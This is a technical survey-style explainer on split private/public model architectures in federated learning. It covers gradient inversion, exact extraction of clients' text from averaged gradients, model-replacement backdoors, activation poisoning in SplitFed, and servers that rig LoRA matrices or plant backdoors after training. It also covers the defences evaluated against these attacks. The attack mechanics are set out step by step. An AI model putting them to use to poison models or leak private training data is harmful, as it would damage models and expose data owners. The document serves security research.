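# Split private and public model architectures in secure federated training

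## Who holds what: the parties, the model parts and the threats

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with several parties, such as hospitals, banks or phone owners. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the adjusted parameters (the numbers that training changes) to a server, which combines them into a new common model. Split private and public architectures divide the model as well as the data. One party keeps some of the parameters to itself, and the participants share the rest. "Public" usually means shared with those participants, and only rarely published to the world.

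Designers want the split to hide the model from the parties who supply data, hide the data from the party who supplies the model, and limit the damage that either can do to training. A scheme that does one of these well can do nothing toward the other two.

The model owner holds the model, or will receive it when training ends, and wants to keep its parameters secret from everyone else. The model owner often also runs the server. A data owner, or client, holds training data and wants to keep it secret from everyone else.

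### One round of ordinary federated learning

Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini (2025), in *FuSeFL*, set out the ordinary procedure in four steps. The server sends the current model to a group of clients. Each client trains it on local data. The clients return their trained models, and the server merges them. Then the cycle starts again, and it continues until the model stops improving. The usual merging rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which takes a weighted mean:

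$$w_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\, w_t^k$$

Client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples held by all $K$ clients, and $w_t^k$ is the full set of parameters it returns in round $t$. A hospital with 600 of the federation's 1,000 records gets a weight of 0.6 in the average. In many systems the clients send only the change they made (the update), and the server averages the changes and adds the result to the old model. This produces the same new model, because the server knows which parameters each client started from.

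Training adjusts each parameter using a gradient, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's error on the client's data. If a client takes a single training step, its update is the gradient times a constant, the learning rate. The update therefore depends on the client's data, and anyone who sees it can try to reconstruct that data.

### The private part and the public part

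Write the parameters as two blocks, $w = (w_{\text{priv}}, w_{\text{pub}})$. The model needs both blocks to make a prediction, but the server averages only what the clients send:

$$w_{\text{pub},\,t+1} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\, w_{\text{pub},\,t}^k$$

The same does not happen to $w_{\text{priv}}$. If the model owner keeps that block, only one copy exists, and the data owners need a way to train without a copy of it. They might split the network with the server at a cut layer and run it jointly, or train against a substitute for the block. If each data owner keeps its own private block instead, there are $K$ different versions of $w_{\text{priv}}$, and the federation ends up with $K$ models that share only their public part. Ordinary federated learning is the case in which $w_{\text{priv}}$ is empty.

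Parameters can be left out of the average and still not be private. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained a classifier of hand-drawn sketches across ten clients and averaged only its last layer, the head, which has 12,810 of the model's 970,762 parameters (1.32%). Every client also had a frozen copy of the other 98.68%, because a client cannot train the head without running the rest of the network. The whole model was therefore public for an owner who worries about copying.

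The same goes for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to shrink the part that clients train. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and adds to it a product $BA$, where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ is typically between 1 and 64, according to *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the client trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Small trainable attachments like these are often called adapters.

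In federated LoRA, the server averages the changes to $A$ and $B$ and leaves $W$ unchanged. *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) explains that this reduces traffic, memory use and computation for clients whose devices may be short of bandwidth, memory and computing power. The standard arrangement does not keep the owner's model secret from clients, because each client downloads all of $W$ before training begins.

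### Why the ordinary arrangement fails both sides

The model owner risks theft, because every client receives the complete model and can save a copy. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini point out that the usual remedy, a watermark that lets the owner recognise a stolen model, helps only after the theft. They think the exposure matters most when the clients are large institutions, since the model may be a valuable asset and may carry traces of its training data.

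The data owner's problem is less obvious, because the records never leave home. The main attack is gradient inversion, which reconstructs training data from the gradients or updates computed on it. In the standard version, which Valadi, Hoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe, the attacker starts with a guess at the input, perhaps random noise, and computes the gradient that the guess would have produced. It then adjusts the guess, over and over, to bring that gradient closer to the real one:

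$$\arg\min_{x,y}\; d\big(\nabla_w L(x,y),\; \nabla_w L(x^*,y^*)\big)$$

The pair $(x^*, y^*)$ is the client's true input and label, $(x, y)$ is the attacker's guess, $L$ is the training error and $d$ measures the distance between two gradients.

Some information leaks without any search. In a classifier, each class $c$ has a bias, which is a constant in the last layer. To compute its gradient, the client takes the probability the model gave to $c$ on each example, subtracts one if $c$ was the right answer, and averages the results. Only examples of class $c$ can contribute a negative term. A negative gradient therefore proves that the client holds at least one example of that class, which is already a privacy breach if the classes are diagnoses.

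Recovering the examples themselves is harder, at least for pictures. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave a curious server one client's update from a single training step on five sketches. The server recovered the full set of labels, but only when a tuning weight was within a narrow range. Its reconstructed drawings looked like generic members of their class and averaged 0.130 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. When the server saw only the average of ten clients' updates, it got 75.0% of the label counts right, worse than the 80.0% a uniform guess would have got.

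Valadi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale. They attacked modern image models at full resolution under conditions that favoured the attacker, and recovered partly recognisable pictures from only one, Swin-T. They argue that many earlier successes depended on simplified networks or on clients running the model in a mode that real training does not use. They also describe a pilot by two Swedish healthcare providers to predict readmission after heart failure. The project went no further because the national privacy authority concluded that inversion of the local weights might expose patient information. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) also advises against assuming that the exchanged data or the finished models are anonymous.

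Attackers do much better with text. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 80.2% of other clients' sentences word for word. Their attacker is an ordinary client that follows the rules, not the server.

The attacker receives the model before and after a round. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by the learning rate gives the average gradient $G$ of all $c$ clients. The attacker knows its own gradient and removes it:

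$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{adv}}}{c-1}$$

The remainder, $R$, is the average gradient of the other clients. In language models with separate tables for input and output words, the non-zero rows of the input table's gradient correspond to the words those clients used. The attacker assembles candidate sentences from these words, preferring those that fit the gradient and read like natural language. It computes the gradient each candidate would have produced and checks whether $R$ contains it at a consistent strength. It then subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences from $R$ and searches again, since sentences with weaker signals are now easier to detect.

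With four clients contributing 32 sentences each, the first pass found 51 of the 128 sentences and the later passes, which depend on the subtraction, found 49 more, with no false positives. The earlier attacks that Shrikanth and colleagues ran for comparison recovered no sentence exactly in any setting.

The attack works fully only on one family of language models, in which two components of each layer run in parallel. On GPT-2, which has a different design, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences and got 38 of them right. Recovery falls towards zero as the average covers more text. Long sentences also cause errors. With a cap of 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), a third of the accepted sentences were wrong. Adding random noise to the shared gradient stopped the attack at every noise level tested, but clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, did not reduce recovery.

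In real deployments, clients usually take many training steps before they report, which might be expected to help the data owner. The server sees only the starting and final weights, and the update mixes the gradients from all the steps. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) shows that an attack designed for a single step fits such an update worse as the number of steps grows. But Shrikanth and colleagues saw no change in recovery across 20 combinations of step counts and learning rates. Both results can be true if the weights hardly moved during those steps.

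The other is LoRA, where a client reveals only the gradients of two thin matrices. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) explains, for image models, that different inputs can then produce the same gradients. This makes inversion harder, but a dishonest server can weaken that protection by preparing the matrices in advance.

### Poisoning, and how one client in ten can win the average

Data owners can also attack the model. In data poisoning, they train on bad examples. The simplest form is label flipping, where a data owner relabels examples of one class as another and then trains as usual. In model poisoning, they alter the update itself. Either method can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A backdoored model passes ordinary accuracy tests, so researchers also measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs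 for which the model gives the attacker's output.

Model poisoning is the more powerful method. Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data and one parameter is currently 2.0. Nine honest clients each propose a change of +0.1, while the tenth wants the value to become 5.0, a change of +3.0. If the tenth client sends +3.0, the average change is (0.9 + 3.0) / 10 = 0.39, so the honest clients dilute the attack and the parameter moves only to 2.39. But if it multiplies its change by ten and sends +30, the average is (0.9 + 30) / 10 = 3.09 and the parameter moves to 5.09. The honest clients' changes account for only the 0.09 difference from the attacker's target. The attacker can scale its changes to every parameter in the same way at once.

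Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) called this attack "model replacement" in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. Their general scaling factor is $n/\eta$, where $n$ is the number of participants and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. An attacker who does not know these numbers can raise the factor each round until the backdoor works. In their experiments, one attacker in a single round raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. Backdoor accuracy then slowly declined. On a standard image task, an attacker controlling 1% of participants did as well as a data poisoner controlling 20%.

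A server that inspects updates might catch one 300 times larger than the others. To avoid detection, Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a term to the attacker's training objective that penalises unusual-looking updates. Clients with odd but honest data also send odd updates, which makes the attacker's somewhat harder to identify.

Making the public part small does not remove the danger. Perifanis and Pavlidis let clients change only the head, which holds 1.32% of the parameters, and attackers still planted a backdoor only by training on poisoned sketches. The backdoor succeeded on 21.9% of triggered inputs when 30% of clients were malicious and on 31.3% when half were. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.8 percentage points.

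The FLTrust defence reduced those two success rates to 1.8% and 4.0%. The server computes its own update on a small set of clean data, gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction, and rescales each client update to the length of the server's. Rescaling would also defeat the +30 in the example. The defence had no effect when every client was malicious, and it requires the server to read individual updates, which a privacy-minded data owner would want to prevent.

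### Four threats

A curious party, which cryptographers also call "semi-honest" or "honest-but-curious", follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. A malicious party may do anything, including training on false data or sending false messages. Each of the two roles can be curious or malicious, so there are four threats.

| | Curious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Copies the model | Poisons the model or plants a backdoor |
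| Model owner | Infers the clients' data from what they send | Breaks the protocol to extract data, or plants a backdoor |

A security claim means little unless the reader knows which of these cells it covers. For example, *SplitFed* (2020) assumes that the servers are curious but not malicious, and that they do not collude with the clients or with each other. This is a reasonable starting point, but a result that depends on it does not show security against a malicious server.

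The malicious model owner deserves more attention than it tends to get, because clients are poorly placed to notice it. In the setting of *No More Guessing* (2026), clients train on whatever parameters the server sends without checking them, so the server can choose parameters that make the gradients easy to invert. Sami and colleagues do this to LoRA. Their server prepares both the frozen model and the small matrices so that the gradient of each column of $B$ is a weighted average of the client's tokens, with one token weighted heavily enough for the server to read it off. A matrix of rank $r$ can reveal at most $r$ tokens this way, so the attack targets a different set of positions in each layer and combines the recovered tokens. It works on images as well as text. A model rigged like this may train badly, but Sami and colleagues note that training often runs at night on an idle device,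 with nobody watching the error.

A malicious model owner can plant a backdoor even more easily, because it computes the average and can put anything into the model it sends back.

The grid leaves out conflicts between data owners. A split that protects clients from the server does not necessarily protect them from each other. Shrikanth and colleagues' attacker is a curious client who reads its peers' sentences. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), one malicious client among ten trained only on poison samples aimed at 100 secrets in the other clients' data. This raised the extraction rate for those secrets to between 83% and 100% on every model tested, including five trained with LoRA, without reducing the shared model's performance. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) describes an attacker that manipulates its own gradients to reconstruct its peers' data, and finds that some standard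 defences can make the leak worse.

### The protective tools

Splitting a model is rarely enough protection on its own, and most schemes combine it with one or more general techniques. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, an explainer from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes techniques for input privacy from those for output privacy. Input privacy protects the updates during training, usually with cryptography. A system can have it and still lack output privacy, which limits what the finished model reveals about its training data.

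Differential privacy is the main tool for output privacy. It puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a procedure releases. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

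Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that an observer can hardly tell whether the record was included. In training, the usual method is to clip each contribution to a maximum size and then add random noise. More noise strengthens the guarantee but makes the model less accurate. If the "record" is everything one client holds, the same limit also reduces poisoning, because no client can move the average very far. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this only partly weakened their attack and reduced accuracy on the main task.

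Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates and nothing about any single one. In a common construction, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks like noise to the server, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. This prevents a curious server from inverting one client's gradient. It also shields poisoners, because the server can no longer tell which client sent which update. It would not stop the client described by Shrikanth and colleagues, which needs only the average. The malicious server in *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) is also designed to get around secure aggregation. It corrupts a single adapter before training so that it can reconstruct much of one client's dataset from the sum alone.

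Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted values without decrypting them or learning anything about them. The server can add two ciphertexts, or in stronger versions multiply them, and the holder of the key later decrypts the correct result. Privacy therefore depends heavily on who holds the key. According to Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, homomorphic encryption often slows training by several orders of magnitude.

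Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking shares, so that anyone holding too few of them learns nothing about it. In the additive version, the shares sum to the secret, and all arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, normally a power of two. With a limit of 256, three parties could hold the secret 42 as the shares 200, 17 and 81, which add up to 298, and 298 − 256 = 42. Someone who sees only 200 and 17 learns nothing, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 255, and each would give a different secret.

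The parties can also add two secrets without revealing either. Suppose they share a second secret, 10, as 90, 150 and 26. Each party adds its two shares, which gives 34, 167 and 107 after wrapping around. These sum to 308, and 308 − 256 = 52, which is 42 + 10. Multiplying two secrets is harder because the parties have to exchange messages for every product, and a neural network consists mostly of products. Computing on private inputs like this is called secure multi-party computation, and the amount of communication it needs grows quickly as more parties join.

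## SplitFed: data owners train the first layers, the server trains the rest

In its basic form, SplitFed uses none of this cryptography. A neural network computes in layers, so one party can run the first few and another can run the rest. SplitFed takes this idea from an older method, split learning, in which the client runs the layers up to a cut layer and the server runs those after it. In split learning, clients take turns training and each passes its updated layers to the next, so most are idle most of the time. In *SplitFed*, all clients train at once, and a server merges their layers by federated averaging.

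If the model owner runs the server, the later layers are its private part and the first layers are the public part.

### One round, step by step

The scheme has two servers. The main server trains the later layers, $w^S$, and a smaller "fed server" looks after the clients' layers, $w^C$.

1. The fed server sends the current first layers, $w^C_t$, to every client.
2. Client $k$ runs its records $X_k$ through them. The values that come out at the cut layer are the activations, $A_k = f(X_k;\, w^C_t)$. The client sends $A_k$ and the labels $Y_k$ to the main server.
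3. The main server runs $A_k$ through its own layers, compares the predictions with $Y_k$ and computes the error $L_k$. Working backwards, it obtains the gradient for its own layers and the gradient at the cut, $g_k = \partial L_k / \partial A_k$. It returns only $g_k$.
4. The client finishes the backward pass with the chain rule and updates its copy of the first layers:

$$\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial w^C} = \left(\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial w^C}\right)^{\!\top} g_k$$

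5. The clients send their updated layers to the fed server, which takes the usual weighted average. The main server combines its own gradients with the same weights:

$$w^S_{t+1} = w^S_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial w^S}$$

Clients can repeat steps 2 to 4 several times before step 5. In a second version of the scheme, the main server skips its own averaging. It processes the clients' activations one client at a time, in random order, and updates its layers after each client.

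| Party | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The first layers, its own records, the gradient at the cut | The server's layers, other clients' activations |
| Main server | Every client's activations and labels, its own layers | The records, the first layers |
| Fed server | Every client's version of the first layers | Activations, labels, the later layers |

This separation assumes that nobody colludes. All clients hold the same first layers at the start of a round, so a single client can undo the separation by giving them to the main server. *SplitFed* lets one machine do both servers' jobs only if it averages the clients' layers under homomorphic encryption. Activations can be enough to reconstruct the records, so the design also includes an optional layer of random noise on the client's side.

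Clients who do not want to reveal their labels can use a U-shaped split, in which they keep the last few layers as well as the first. The server returns the output of its middle layers, and the client computes the error locally. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that this doubles the traffic, because each training step sends data across the network four times instead of twice.

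### How much of the model a client controls

A small classifier for 32 × 32 pixel colour pictures might have three convolutional layers, which slide 32, 64 and 128 small filters respectively over their input. A pooling step after each one halves the width and height. Two fully connected layers follow, with 256 and 10 outputs. Each filter in the first layer has 27 weights and a bias, so that layer has 32 × 28 = 896 of the network's 620,362 parameters.

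| | Cut after the first convolutional layer | Cut after the third |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters each client trains | 896 (0.14%) | 93,248 (15.0%) |
| Activations sent per picture | 8,192 | 2,048 |

At the early cut, a malicious client can corrupt about a hundredth as many weights. But it sends four times as many activations per picture, and it can falsify those too.

In the example, splitting the model increases traffic. With 500 pictures and the early cut, a client uploads about 4.1 million activation values in every pass and downloads the same number of gradient values. Ordinary federated learning would move 620,362 parameters each way per round. Splitting reduces the client's computation, but it reduces traffic only if the model is large compared with each client's data.

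### The 2022 finding: a fifth of the damage

In *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) made the first empirical study of strong model poisoning against SplitFed. They reported that the attacks reduced accuracy five times less than in federated learning, so the small number of client parameters looked like a security benefit at the time.

The experiments used two image networks, AlexNet and VGG11, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They also used a small custom network trained on FEMNIST, a set of about 805,000 handwritten characters from 3,550 people. In the main experiments, 20% of the clients were malicious and the server was honest.

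The attack came from federated learning, and its only aim was to lower accuracy. The attackers know the honest clients' updates. They compute the average $\nabla^b$ and shift it, parameter by parameter, by a multiple $\gamma$ of the spread between clients:

$$\nabla^m = \nabla^b - \gamma \cdot \text{std}(\nabla_1, \dots, \nabla_n)$$

They then send the version with the largest $\gamma$ that still gets past the server's defence. The two defences were the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter before averaging, and the median, which takes the middle value. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost under the trimmed mean.

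| Network and data | Early cut | Middle cut | Late cut | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 9.05 | 29.39 | 41.42 | 49.3 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 14.68 | 40.93 | 46 | 47 |
| Small network, FEMNIST | 0 | 2.3 | 8 | 18 |

The factor of five applies to AlexNet at its earliest cut. At the late cut on VGG11, the split gave an advantage of one percentage point. With the median defence, the late cut gave no measurable advantage on either CIFAR-10 network. The split kept a clear advantage at every cut only on FEMNIST, where Khan and colleagues had weakened the attack. At full strength the attack had pushed accuracy below 10%, so they lowered the learning rate and ran several clean rounds before the poisoning began.

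Khan and colleagues explain this by the number of parameters an attacker controls. An attacker with more parameters has more directions in which to push the model without standing out, and a SplitFed client has fewer parameters than a federated one. The trend across the cuts is consistent with this, but a later cut gives the attacker more layers as well as more parameters, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. More importantly, the attackers could alter only weights. Khan and colleagues suggested testing falsified activations next.

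### Poisoning the server's layers from outside

A client cannot write to the server's layers, but it supplies the activations and labels from which they learn. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *MISA*, built an attack on this. Their malicious clients poison both halves of the model at once. For the server's half, they replace each activation $x$ with

$$\hat{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{x} - 1.5\,\delta$$

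Here $\bar{x}$ and $\delta$ are the mean and standard deviation of the attackers' activations for that class, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. If the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.4, an activation of 2.6 becomes 0.13 + 1.9 − 0.6 = 1.43. This is low for its class but not extreme, and the false values differ from one another because each includes 5% of the original activation.

For the clients' half of the model, the attackers push their weights as far from the honest average as they can while keeping their total squared distance to the honest clients' weights within the largest such total for any honest client. They do not need to know which defence the server uses.

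Wan and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 malicious clients out of 100. Besides the trimmed mean and the median they tried Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to its neighbours. The accuracy losses, in percentage points, were:

| Defence | Activations only | Client layers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.56 | 22.66 | 37.86 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.57 | 29.96 | 32.97 |
| Krum | 5.90 | 4.82 | 15.19 |

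Wan and colleagues think the combination works because the two halves of the model stop matching each other. The joint attack did more damage than its two parts added together under the median and Krum, but slightly less under the trimmed mean, so the effect is not general. The attack that Khan and colleagues had used, which is tailored to the server's defence, caused a drop of 30.78 points under the median and 42.13 under Krum in the same test. SplitFed was therefore already vulnerable to altered weights at this cut, and falsified activations added to the damage. Every attack also grew stronger as the cut moved later, as Khan and colleagues had found.

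Poisoned data is harder to reconcile with the dimension argument, because the attacker doesn't need to control any parameters directly. In *TOFD*, Xie, Huang and Lyu (2026) tested SplitFed on MNIST handwritten digits, with 20% malicious clients and no defence beyond plain averaging. Altered images reduced accuracy from about 96% to 10.7%, close to random guessing among ten digits, and shifted labels reduced it to 60.0%. A wrong label reaches the main server directly and distorts the gradient of every layer, however few layers the client holds.

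On harder images, the damage from false labels depends on how many clients submit them. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which making 10% of clients malicious reduced class recall (the share of a class that the model recognises) by 12.58%, and making 50% malicious reduced it by up to 47.31%. Liu and colleagues add that the version of SplitFed whose server handles clients one at a time was significantly more vulnerable to label flipping.

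An early cut does make altered weights less harmful. It is no protection against false data and false labels.

### Defences when clients hold different records

In all the experiments so far, the data was horizontally divided, meaning each client had its own records with the same features, like hospitals that run the same tests on different patients. *HealSplit* (2025), an earlier defence for this setting, lists labels, input data, activations, weights, and combinations of these as ways to poison training. Xie and colleagues use the same list, but argue that checking a client's activations before the main server trains on them can catch much of the poisoning, because the effects of whatever the client has falsified tend to appear there.

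The TOFD defence runs on the main server and treats each class separately. For the digit 7, for example, it compares a client's activations with a profile built from activations it accepted in earlier rounds. It treats clients as suspect if their activations are far from the profile.

An honest client with odd handwriting would also look suspicious, so TOFD also adds each suspect to the trusted group and measures how far the group's distribution moves. It clears the suspect if the shift is no larger than the one caused by removing the most influential trusted member. For the remaining suspects, TOFD removes only the examples that lie too far from the class. It then trains a helper model on the rejected examples and penalises the server's layers for matching its predictions. This is meant to counteract poison that still enters through the clients' averaged weights.

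The next table gives the accuracy on MNIST, in per cent, when every client has a similar mix of digits.

| What the attackers poison | Plain averaging | Krum | TOFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10.73 | 91.96 | 92.92 |
| Weights | 18.56 | 91.83 | 93.95 |
| Activations | 91.87 | 77.91 | 95.35 |
| Labels | 60.02 | 89.80 | 92.69 |
| Pictures and activations | 10.69 | 78.90 | 85.81 |
| Labels and activations | 43.01 | 78.45 | 83.70 |

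Krum, a defence from 2017, came within about three points of TOFD against poisoned images, weights or labels. Against poisoned activations, both Krum and the median (75.13%) did worse than no defence. TOFD's main gains are against poisoned activations and mixed attacks.

When clients' data differed and the attackers poisoned both pictures and activations, TOFD's accuracy fell from 91.04% with 5% malicious clients to 79.09% with 25%. Xie and colleagues also tried attackers who know the second test and stay just inside its limit. Some of their poison passed the test and lowered accuracy, but TOFD stayed ahead of the best rival defences on all five datasets.

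These attacks are meant to ruin the model, so there is no attack success rate to report, and the results do not show whether TOFD would stop a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact. TOFD also requires the server to read the activations and labels, so it could not sort examples by class in a U-shaped split, where the server never receives the labels.

Backdoors are a particular problem in U-shaped training, because a malicious client trains both the first layers and the last layers, which produce the output. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on the activations that clients send to the server, with two malicious clients out of ten. On CIFAR-10, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 94% to 4%, while accuracy went from 67% to 68%. SafeSplit, a defence designed for U-shaped training, left the success rate at 32%.

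*ZORRO* (2025) has clients run the defence, since the server cannot inspect layers it never receives. Each client must give the server a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the backdoor check on its own layers. Such a proof lets the server verify that the computation was correct without seeing the private numbers in it.

In older split learning, clients pass their layers from one to the next, so a malicious client can also corrupt the layers it hands over. *Pigeon-SL* (2025) assumes at most $N$ malicious clients and sorts all clients into $N+1$ clusters, so at least one cluster is entirely honest. The server keeps one cluster's result per round. The last client in that cluster passes its layers to $N+1$ clients, at least one of whom is honest. If the layers were corrupted, the honest client's activations on a known example will not match those the server received before the handover, and the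 server then discards the cluster and goes back a round.

### Defences when clients hold different features

Data is vertically divided when the parties hold different information about the same people, for example when one institution has their incomes and another their repayment records. Each client then has its own first layers for its own features, and nobody averages them. The server, which usually holds the labels, joins the clients' activations for each person and trains the later layers on them.

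A malicious client in this setting cannot change the labels, so to plant a backdoor, as in the VILLAIN attack, it must first find out which records belong to the class it wants the model to output. It can do this using the gradients it gets back or a small labelled sample of its own. It then adds a fixed pattern to its activations for those records, and the server's layers learn to associate the pattern with the class. The client can later add the pattern to any record's activations to make the model output that class.

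SecureSplit was built for this case. Poisoned activations are hard to tell from clean ones as they arrive, so the server first compresses them to two dimensions with a method that keeps neighbours together, and then expands them again with a non-linear transformation that exaggerates the remaining differences. It finds the median point and the radius $R$ that takes in the nearest half of the activations. Keeping only that half would waste clean data, so it enlarges the radius:

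$$R_{\text{adp}} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right) R$$

The constant $\alpha$ is 1.5, and $\sigma$ is the variance of the transformed activations. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the radius grows by half. If it is 8.5, which may be a sign of poisoning, the radius grows by only a tenth. The server trains on the activations that fall within the radius. Without the two transformations, VILLAIN still succeeded 61% of the time on CIFAR-10 against a filter that kept the nearest half.

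*ProtoGuard-SL* (Shui, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the server's labels instead. For each class, the server computes a prototype, the median of that class's activations. It then gives every record a profile of its similarities to all the prototypes. A clean picture of a cat should resemble the cat prototype strongly, the dog prototype somewhat and the lorry prototype hardly at all. A poisoned record tends to have an unusual profile for its label. The server ranks the records in each class by how far they depart from the typical profile and removes the most atypical.

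Both groups used four clients, one of them malicious. "Before" in the table means under attack with no defence.

| Defence and data | Attack | Accuracy, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureSplit, CIFAR-10 | VILLAIN | 84%, 85% | 76%, 6% |
| SecureSplit, MNIST | VILLAIN | 97%, 96% | 92%, 2% |
| SecureSplit, CINIC-10 | VILLAIN | 65%, 67% | 73%, 4% |
| SecureSplit, ImageNette | VILLAIN | 71%, 74% | 77%, 6% |
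| SecureSplit, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 83%, 87% | 79%, 8% |
| ProtoGuard-SL, CIFAR-10 | VILLAIN | 80%, 83% | 92%, 6% |
| ProtoGuard-SL, SVHN | VILLAIN | 83%, 87% | 95%, 5% |
| ProtoGuard-SL, Bank Marketing | VILLAIN | 84%, 85% | 95%, 8% |

The figures do not show which defence is better, because the attackers poisoned 1% of the activations in the SecureSplit tests and 5% in the ProtoGuard-SL tests, and the training schedules also differed.

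SecureSplit has the stronger evidence, because Dou and colleagues also tested it against an attacker who knows exactly how the filter works. This attacker searches for the strongest pattern that still fits inside the radius. SecureSplit's worst result in that test came with three malicious clients out of eight, when the attack succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 97% without a defence. However, the filter relies on most activations being clean, and the tests went no higher than 10% poisoned.

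Shui and colleagues tested their filter against three attacks, all older than the filter. The filter is also strict by default, keeping a record only if its rank-based score is above 0.5. In a class of 100 records, it discards 49 even when no one is attacking. This did not reduce accuracy on the datasets they used, but a hospital with 100 cases of a rare disease might not want to lose almost half of them.

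### When the server is the attacker

A malicious server can change its own layers freely. The clients' layers are harder to manipulate because the server sees neither them nor the raw inputs. But the server controls the gradient at the cut, and the client's layers change only in response to that gradient. *SplitOut* (2023) concludes that the server fully determines what a client learns. A server can therefore return gradients for a task the client did not agree to, which researchers call training hijacking.

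Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, were the first to try planting a backdoor this way. They gave the server considerable advantages. It held the labels, knew the design of the clients' layers and had its own data of the same kind. In one version, the server secretly ran an extra client on pictures with a trigger and mixed that client's error into the gradients it returned to the honest clients.

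The attack mostly failed. Its success rate on MNIST reached 100% at best, but with one simple network it collapsed once the cut moved to the third layer. On a larger network it stayed near zero almost everywhere. A likely reason is that the honest client runs only clean images through its layers, so those layers never process the trigger during training. This matters less with an early cut, because the trigger passes through the client's few layers largely intact and the server's layers can learn it.

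Later attacks were more successful. According to Liu and colleagues, the attackers train an imitation of the client's layers on similar public data and teach it to respond to a trigger. The attackers then use the gradients returned to the client to make the client's real layers more like the imitation, so those layers learn to detect a trigger the client has never seen.

This attack requires manipulated gradients, which the client can look for. In *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021), the client occasionally trains on deliberately wrong labels. An honest server's gradients should then differ clearly from the usual ones, while those from a server pursuing another task will hardly change. *SplitOut* compares the server's gradients with examples of honest ones and flags outliers, with almost perfect accuracy in its tests. The client has to produce those examples by simulating some training,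 which is a problem if it chose split learning because its computer is weak. With either method, the client can stop training before the attack has taken full effect.

Neither check helps if the server acts honestly until training ends. *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a server that returns only honest gradients and records the activations it receives. After training, it uses these activations and a public dataset about a tenth the size of the clients' data to build a backdoor into its own layers. The complete model then contains the backdoor even though the clients' layers are clean. Clients can't prevent this by withholding their labels, because the attack was designed for U-shaped training, in which they already do so.

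In SplitFed, the fed server can tamper with the clients' layers even more easily. Like a malicious server in ordinary federated learning, it can insert a backdoor directly into the average it sends back. SplitGuard and *SplitOut* might not detect this, because they check only the gradients from the main server.

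## Split language models: what the model owner can learn from activations and gradients

The U-shaped split also lets data owners fine-tune language models that are too big for their own machines. *FedSEA-LLaMA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the whole model took 28.2 GB of graphics memory, but a client needed only 3.4 GB because a server ran most of the model. The server never receives the client's text, but its operator might be able to work out the text from the numbers it does receive.

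### One training step

LLaMA2-7B is a stack of 32 transformer blocks of identical design. The client keeps the first one to three blocks (part A) and the last one to three (part C), and the server keeps the rest (part B). If the client keeps one block at each end, the server holds 30. Each part has its own LoRA adapters, and training changes only the adapters.

1. The client cuts its text into tokens and runs them through part A. It adds random noise to the resulting activations, $h_A$, and sends them to the server.
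2. The server runs $h_A$ through part B and returns the output, $h_B$.
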